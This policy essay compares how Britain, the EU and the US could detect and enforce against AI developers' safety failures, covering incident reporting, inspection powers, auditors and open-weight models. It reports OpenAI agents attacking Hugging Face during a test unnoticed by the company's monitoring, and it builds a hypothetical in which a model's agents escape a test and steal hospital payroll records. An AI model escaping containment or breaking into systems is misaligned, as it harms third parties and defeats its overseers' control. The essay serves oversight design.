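Detecting violations is often the hardest part of enforcement, and a fine's power to deter them depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue expects to lose $100 million in sales if it reports an embarrassing incident. The largest fine under the EU's rules for AI models would be 3% of its revenue, or $1.2 billion. If the company cares only about money, it will report the incident when the chance of discovery is above 100 ÷ 1,200, or about 8%. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. With a fine of $120 million, the chance of discovery would have to be above about 83%.

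### Ten gaps in British law

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, gives the fullest list of what Britain lacks. The committee, made up of 11 MPs from three parties, began its inquiry in October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, as it announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It heard from the AI Security Institute and senior officials last.

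The committee identified ten gaps, which fall into three groups.

| What is missing | The committee's gaps |
|---|---|
| Rules to enforce | Definitions of harms and acceptable risk; evidence of safety before release; controls on training, containment and use inside the company |
| Ways to find out | Legal powers of access to models; independent verification of safety claims; mandatory incident reports; protection for whistleblowers |
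| Ways to act | Power to restrict or halt deployment; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse; liability and redress |

The committee wants the government to close all ten. It objects that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or learn of incidents, which companies need not disclose. On verification and the power to halt deployment, its main concern is that a company can at present release a model even if the institute disagrees that it is safe.

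These four recommendations depend on one another. Guaranteed access would help the institute identify a dangerous model, but the model could still go on sale if nobody could halt its release. A minister who halted a release without independent tests would struggle to defend the decision in court. Incident reports also need outside checks, since companies miss some incidents.

The gap in rules for AI use inside the company may be among the most important. A law that applied only to the sale of finished models might not have covered OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face during a test in July.

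The committee leaves it to the government, which answers to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. It also recommends combining five approaches: targeted laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. A general duty would cover dangers lawmakers haven't thought of, but an inspector would find it much harder to apply than a five-day reporting deadline.

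Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. The committee found that many British regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates their work. It also objected that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. For example, if a council's chatbot gives disabled residents wrong advice, the council may be liable for a fault that only the developer can find and fix.

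### The government's answer so far

The government does not appear to have replied formally to the Commons report. By convention it has two months, so a reply is due in mid-January 2027. Before the report appeared, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in his October speech he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

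Prime Minister Burnham came closest to a reply on 30 November, when he set out four principles. Two of them correspond to gaps the committee identified. He wants developers to report incidents rapidly and independent experts to check how companies manage risks. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham suggested that these experts could work inside the companies. Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed the committee's report.

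But Burnham offered the principles as the basis for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", and did not promise to put them into British law. The Prime Minister's Office said he had "asked" the companies to be transparent, and did not mention any power to demand a model or stop its release.

The government's firmest legal promise is to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Providers of essential services, data centres and managed IT services would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This would help the authorities learn about attacks, but it puts the duty on the victims. If a developer's AI agents broke into a hospital's IT supplier, the supplier would have to report it but the developer would not. Government departments may not have to report attacks either, because ministers have so far promised only to review whether the rules should cover government services.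 The clause on inspecting AI companies could fill part of the gap if Parliament passes it.

### The powers of the EU AI Office

The EU has many of the powers the Commons committee wants. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers on 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began. The AI Office does this work for the Commission. As 高 explains, four articles of the AI Act contain its main powers.

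Under Article 91 the office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or if the office suspects a serious risk across the union, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The developer must then provide access, which can include the source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to test the model. Under Article 93 the Commission can require the developer to correct a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

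Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access or supplying misleading information. Without that power, a company with something to hide would be better off withholding information.

Outsiders can report problems to the office in three ways. Any person or organisation can complain about a suspected violation, companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, and people who work with a developer can use a confidential whistleblowing tool. The office may need all three, since Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from "a company blog post".

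So far the office has mostly asked developers for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler warns that they were less simple than the title suggests. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or ordered a model off the market. This is unsurprising after four months, because a fine based on a hasty investigation may be overturned on appeal.

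Staffing is a bigger concern. The evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff, but no power to compel anyone. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 EU member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point, though the deadline was the previous August. These national delays matter less for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises directly, than for AI used in hiring or lending.

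### An unreported incident in Britain and the EU

This invented case shows where each system would stop. Suppose Parliament has passed the cyber bill without the clause on AI companies. An American developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue sells its models in Britain and the EU and has signed the EU's code of practice. On 1 March 2027 it tests a new model internally. The model's agents escape from the test, break into a company that runs the payroll for hospitals in Leeds and Lyon, and copy staff records. The developer discovers this on 3 March, ends the test and tells nobody.

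| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's deadline for reporting | None | 8 March, under the code |
| How the authorities learn of the attack | The payroll company reports an intruder | The payroll company reports an intruder |
| How they learn who caused it | A former employee tells the AI Security Institute | A former employee uses the AI Office's whistleblowing tool |
| Who can demand the test records | At most the data protection regulator, for matters concerning personal data | The AI Office |
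| Strongest remedy against the model | None | An order to restrict or withdraw it, and a fine of up to $1.2 billion |

In Britain the investigation could easily go no further than the payroll company. Its records may show only that the attack came from rented servers in Ohio, and neither the company nor the police would have reason to suspect an AI developer. If a former employee comes forward, the institute can ask the developer for the test records, but the developer can refuse, and no British regulator can order safer testing or halt sales of the model. A criminal case would also be difficult, because British hacking law requires that a person knew the access was unauthorised, and nobody at the developer told the agents to break in.

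The EU case also depends on the former employee, but it gets further. If she contacts the AI Office on 20 April, the developer will already be 43 days late, and the office can demand the records. The developer's lawyers would probably argue that the duty to report did not apply because the new model was not yet on the EU market. They might add that stolen staff records are not a "serious incident" as the Act defines it, since nobody died and no hospital closed. The code's five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the code has only limited legal effect. A court could take years to settle both arguments.

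If the Commission won, it would still have to collect the money. A company that earns billions in Europe would probably pay, because otherwise it would lose those sales. The Commission would have much less leverage over a developer with few European customers, or one that the American government had ordered not to hand over its test records.

If Britain closed the gaps the Commons committee identified, the British case could go about as far as the European one. Britain would still have less influence over the developer than the EU because its market is smaller, and the committee acknowledges that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's legal reach. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) similarly thinks Britain's G20 plans need both the United States and China on board.

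### Should the institute be the regulator?

Britain could fill its largest gap quickly by giving the AI Security Institute the powers it lacks. The campaign group ControlAI wants to make the institute an independent regulator that can oversee developers and enforce safety standards for frontier models. A tester who found a serious danger could then stop an imminent release without having to persuade another agency. Specialists are also scarce, and if a country divides them between a laboratory and a regulator, the regulator may have too few to understand the laboratory's reports.

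The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, by contrast, recommends an independent technical body that improves testing methods, promotes international standards and supports outside assessments, but does not regulate. The Ada Lovelace Institute called in July for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when harms appear. It found that the AI Security Institute's tests were disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

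One reason to keep the roles apart is that people may be more candid with a body that cannot punish them, and aviation provides some evidence for this. In 1975 the American aviation regulator set up a scheme for pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes. Many did not trust an agency that could take away their licences, so the following year the regulator handed the scheme to NASA, which could not punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the reports and has received more than two million. A developer's engineers might likewise tell a laboratory about a near miss that they would hide from a body that could fine their employer.

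The comparison is imperfect because a pilot who reports a mistake risks a career, while a developer mainly risks money and reputation. The American regulator also rewards honesty by waiving some penalties for pilots who report promptly. A combined institute could copy that rule without splitting in two.

Scientific credibility is another reason. A body that has approved a model has a motive not to discover later that the model was dangerous. If every test might lead to a fine, its lawyers may also prefer old tests that courts have already accepted to new ones that might reveal something unexpected. But these problems are not inevitable. Since 2013, Britain's medicines regulator has included a laboratory that tests vaccine batches, and scientists around the world still rely on the laboratory's reference materials.

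Vaccine testing differs from AI testing in two ways that favour keeping AI testing and enforcement separate for now. The law already requires manufacturers to submit vaccine samples, so the laboratory does not depend on their goodwill. Its methods are also well established, while AI testers still disagree about how much computing to allow. A country like Britain, with a strong laboratory and several experienced regulators, should therefore probably keep the roles apart until AI testing methods are more settled. A country with only a dozen testers has too few people to staff two bodies. It could put both roles in one, as the EU has, but have different managers decide on test results and on penalties.

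### How a regulator could commission the institute's tests

Separating the institute from the regulator also creates a risk that a model will go on sale while the regulator waits for more evidence to support the institute's warning. A law can reduce this risk by setting out how the two bodies work together.

The regulator would start with a specific question, such as whether a model exceeds the legal threshold for hacking. It would use its own powers to demand the model and then give the institute access. The institute would run a test it had already published, so the developer could not complain that the test was invented for this case. The institute would send the results to the developer, which would have five working days to point out factual errors. It would then send the results and the developer's comments to the regulator. The regulator would have ten working days to act or explain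 in writing why it had not, even if the score was too close to the threshold to be conclusive.

Commissioned tests need their own money and staff, or they would crowd out research. In the earlier budget for 40 technical staff, 16 people ran eight full tests a year. Each test cost about $400,000 in staff and $80,000 in computing, before overheads. The regulator could cover these costs with a levy on large developers in proportion to their sales. It would collect the levy whether or not a model passed, so the institute would have nothing to gain from a lenient result.

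The hardest question is how the institute should handle information that companies give it voluntarily. Companies would soon stop sharing information if the institute passed it all to the regulator, but if the institute passed on nothing, it might have to keep quiet about a model that was about to cause serious harm. A workable rule would let the institute warn the regulator of an imminent danger to life or essential services, but bar the regulator from using the company's disclosure as grounds for a fine. The regulator could still use its legal powers to demand the same records.

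### Private auditors

A government can also let private firms do much of the routine checking. An auditor might read a developer's safety framework, ask for the test records and look for promises the developer has not kept. This takes less computing power than testing a model, and the state does not have to employ every inspector. The companies in the White House accord have already promised to hire such auditors.

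Customers and regulators then need a way to tell a competent auditor from a bad one. Accreditation provides this by having an official body assess auditors. In Britain that body is the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it could certify AI testing firms that meet requirements drawn up with the institute's help. For laboratories in other fields, UKAS examines methods and equipment, watches staff at work and reviews their results on samples for which the organisers know the correct result. A similar test for AI auditors could give each firm a model with a few planted faults and count how many the firm finds.

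Accreditation shows that an auditor can find a fault, but not that it will report one. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor that writes harsh reports may lose the next contract. The developer may also control what the public sees. Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. There may have been good security reasons for the redactions, but readers of the published version cannot judge whether there were.

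The best evidence on handling this conflict comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on an experiment. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. Under the old system, auditors had often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The new auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then cut their pollution.

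An AI regulator could copy all of this by assigning auditors from the accredited list, paying them from the levy and asking the institute to repeat a sample of their work. If the institute repeated one audit in ten, a firm that falsified four reports would face a 34% chance that at least one would be checked (1 − 0.9⁴). Repeating one in four would raise this to 68%. The auditors would need to know that they could lose their accreditation for a false report.

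There are few frontier developers, so the auditing market may be too small to support many independent firms. Auditors may also hope for jobs with the companies they examine. A government should therefore keep its own ability to test rather than rely on private reports alone.

### The American proposals

Two American proposals from autumn 2026 would have the federal government do more of the checking. *Guardrails for growth* starts with gaps in the law, while *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* draws on how the United States already handles nuclear material, dangerous pathogens and weapons. The framework centres on a common scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together and publish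 it within six months.

The framework would also place federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to buildings and models and would check safeguards during development, but would stay out of content moderation and business decisions. For AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, the framework would add independent tests before use and penalties for companies that knowingly hide serious risks.

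Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a different plan on 7 October. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set the standards, government and private testers would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers comply. Developers would have to report safety incidents, including cases of AI unsafely improving itself without human instruction. An aide said national security experts might test whether models help with biological weapons, while private testers might examine whether agents deceive their operators.

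| | Safety and Security Framework | Cantwell's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Hazard levels with matching safeguards | NIST standards, with closer oversight of dangerous systems |
| Checking | Federal examiners inside companies | Continuous testing by government and private testers, plus audits |
| Penalties | Civil liability and penalties, under the heading of defence AI | Undecided, possibly civil or criminal |

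Inspectors could use the hazard scale to check whether a company has the safeguards its model's level requires. But six months is very little time for many agencies to agree on a scale. They could probably publish the levels in that time, but not reliable tests for deciding a model's level.

An examiner who attends engineers' meetings can learn about an escaped agent without waiting for a whistleblower. But an examiner who relied on OpenAI's own monitoring would have missed the July attack on Hugging Face, as OpenAI did. Examiners should therefore spend much of their time testing companies' monitoring, for instance by releasing a harmless agent that breaks the rules and timing how long the company takes to notice.

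Supervisors can also find problems and still fail to get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had already identified many of its problems, and 31 of their warnings were still open. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that the supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix the problems. Examiners who spend years at one company may also start to adopt its view of problems. The American nuclear regulator, which keeps inspectors at every power station, limits this risk by moving them to another site after a few years.

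Cantwell's plan leaves out the penalties, which her staff expect to settle in negotiations. Since the Democrats have won the Senate, she is likely to chair the committee from January. Its current chair, the Republican Ted Cruz, has also called for "independent judges" in AI safety. The parties may therefore agree more easily on outside checking than on state laws, which Cruz wants a federal standard to address.

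### When nobody can recall the model

All these systems assume that an authority can still stop a model after something goes wrong. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off in minutes, but the developer of an open-weight model can only stop offering new copies.

Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights on a Monday and 50,000 people download them by Friday, when testers discover that the model gives detailed help with attacks on water systems. The AI Office can order the developer to withdraw the model, and the websites that host it may delete their copies, but the 50,000 downloaded copies would remain. The office could fine the developer up to €15 million even if it has little revenue, but it would need a way to collect the money. National authorities might be able to stop a European bank from using the model, but they could not stop a criminal who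 keeps a copy on a home computer.

Safeguards therefore have to come before release, which is why the Commons committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap. A law could require developers to test a model after retraining it to remove its safeguards, since some users will do the same. It could also require them to offer the model only through their own servers for the first 90 days, so that they could still withdraw it if a serious danger appeared. This delay would mostly burden researchers and small companies that want to run or adapt the model themselves, so it should apply only above a stated level of capability.

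These rules would bind a developer in London or Paris, and perhaps one that wants European customers, but not a developer in Hangzhou that gives its model away and has no business in Europe. Narayan conceded in October that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island". Britain's main defence against such a model is to repair the systems of water companies and hospitals during the four to seven months that open models have recently taken to catch up at hacking.
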